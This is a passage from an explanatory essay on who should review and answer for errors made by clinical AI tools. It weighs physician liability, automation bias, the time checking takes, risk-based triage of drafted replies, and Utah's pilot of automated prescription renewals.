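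The paper also lists signs that the reviews lead to improvement, such as changed thresholds, better responses and growing agreement between automated and human ratings. Growing agreement could mean that the software is learning from the clinicians, or that the clinicians see its ratings first and have started to defer to them. Hiding the software's rating until the clinician has entered one would distinguish between these explanations.

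### Who bears the risk of a missed error

Critics of clinician review think it protects developers and hospitals better than it protects patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable failsafe.

In one example, an endocrinologist judges a nodule on a thyroid scan to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. The tool has added work and legal risk to the option the doctor believes is correct, so even a doctor with no automation bias might order the biopsy because it is easier to defend.

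Checking also takes time. In the title of a commentary, Hudes asks who pays physicians to catch a medical AI's errors, and for many tools the answer may be nobody. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and takes two minutes to check each note spends 40 minutes checking. If the clinic has already filled the time saved by the AI scribe with more appointments, the doctor has to check faster or stay late, and the doctor's signature carries the same legal weight either way.

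Emergency clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions to their discharge documents, so the argument that clinician review shifts liability without adding safety is too strong as a general claim. It is strongest when the reviewer has neither the time nor the information to find the error. Liability could also push doctors to refuse a poor tool. The Ohio physicians voted against drafted replies, although they gave workload as their reason.

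*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility. The paper holds that accountability depends on what each party can know and control. On that principle, a doctor would be responsible for approving a drug after the patient had mentioned an allergy to it in the consultation. The hospital would be responsible for giving a doctor one minute to check a summary of a 200-page chart, and the developer for a failure it had seen in testing but not disclosed.

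Responsibility will be harder to assign in real cases. As Cognizant notes, an output also depends on the data, on how the hospital configured the software and on later updates, so each party can blame another. A good record would help to settle such disputes. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes Decision2Care, a system that limits a model to a fixed set of actions and stores the evidence available at each stage and the probability assigned to each option. A clinician can approve, modify or reject a proposed order, and investigators can later retrace a missed diagnosis step by step. Its developers have so far tested it only on past cases, so nobody yet knows how clinicians would use the record or whether patients would benefit.

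### Who should own the decision

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend the clinician's role for reasons other than catching errors. They accept that models can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that treatment has no single correct answer. Someone has to choose which risks a particular patient should accept, and patients often differ from those in the trials behind a guideline, so a doctor may be right to depart from the textbook answer. They define the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows".

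This is a claim about responsibility, so more accurate models don't refute it. A patient who has to choose between a risky operation and a shorter life may want to decide with someone who will still be there if it goes badly. GPT-4's high score in the management trial is weak evidence against Parsons and Rodman's claim, because no patient had to live with the decisions.

Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome, a condition that brings them closer to the critics. A doctor who approves 40 drafted replies without thinking about them is liable for them but doesn't meet this condition. The argument therefore supports giving clinicians enough time to decide and doesn't justify a nominal signature.

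The claim that accountable clinicians weigh options differently is reasonable, but it doesn't show that accountability makes them good at finding errors. In a September 2026 study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in GPT-4o's medical information and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, so nobody had a real stake. But the radiologists in the screening study by Evans and colleagues thought they were treating real patients, and they also missed many of the added cancers.

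The alternative is to stop requiring a clinician to approve everything. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls one such arrangement "human on the loop". The AI acts first but passes cases that meet preset criteria, such as high uncertainty, to staff, who also review a selection of the other cases afterwards.

Dividing the work this way can make better use of limited time. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 drafted replies, 20 of them unsafe, and has 500 minutes to check them. As before, assume that an error takes five minutes on average to find. If clinicians spend half a minute on every reply, they catch about 10% of the unsafe ones, and 18 go out. If software picks out the riskiest 100 replies and these include half of the unsafe ones, clinicians can spend five minutes on each and catch six of the ten, so 14 unsafe replies go out in total. The division helps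 whenever the 100 selected replies include more than about 15% of the unsafe ones. Random selection would include 10%, so the software doesn't need to be very good at sorting.

The obvious objection is that 900 patients receive a reply that nobody read before it was sent. Some will want to know this, and AB 3030 would require the clinic to tell them. It would also be hard to hold the clinician responsible for those messages, so the hospital would have to accept responsibility, as most parents in the imaging survey expected, or pass some of it to the developer. This may be an advantage, since the parties that can improve the software would then bear more of the consequences of its mistakes.

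Utah has gone further and is piloting software that does one narrow task, renewing prescriptions. A renewal usually involves less judgement than a new treatment, and the software can work from a fixed list of drugs and exclusions. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor may also come to harm. But some renewals need the judgement that Parsons and Rodman describe. A doctor might use the request to ask about dizziness, notice an overdue blood test or stop a drug that the patient no longer needs.

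The evidence needed before removing physician review depends on how much harm an error could do. If physicians checked 250 renewals of one type of drug and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That might be acceptable if most mistakes led to a needless phone call, but not if they led to a dangerous dose. The physicians might also have missed some mistakes, so a trial period that relies on their review also needs an independent check.

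FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for state medical boards, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. The 2024 policy holds the physician accountable for any harm from AI. If no physician takes part in a prescription renewal, the boards will have to decide whether to hold accountable the doctor who first prescribed the drug, a doctor employed by the software company, or nobody they license.
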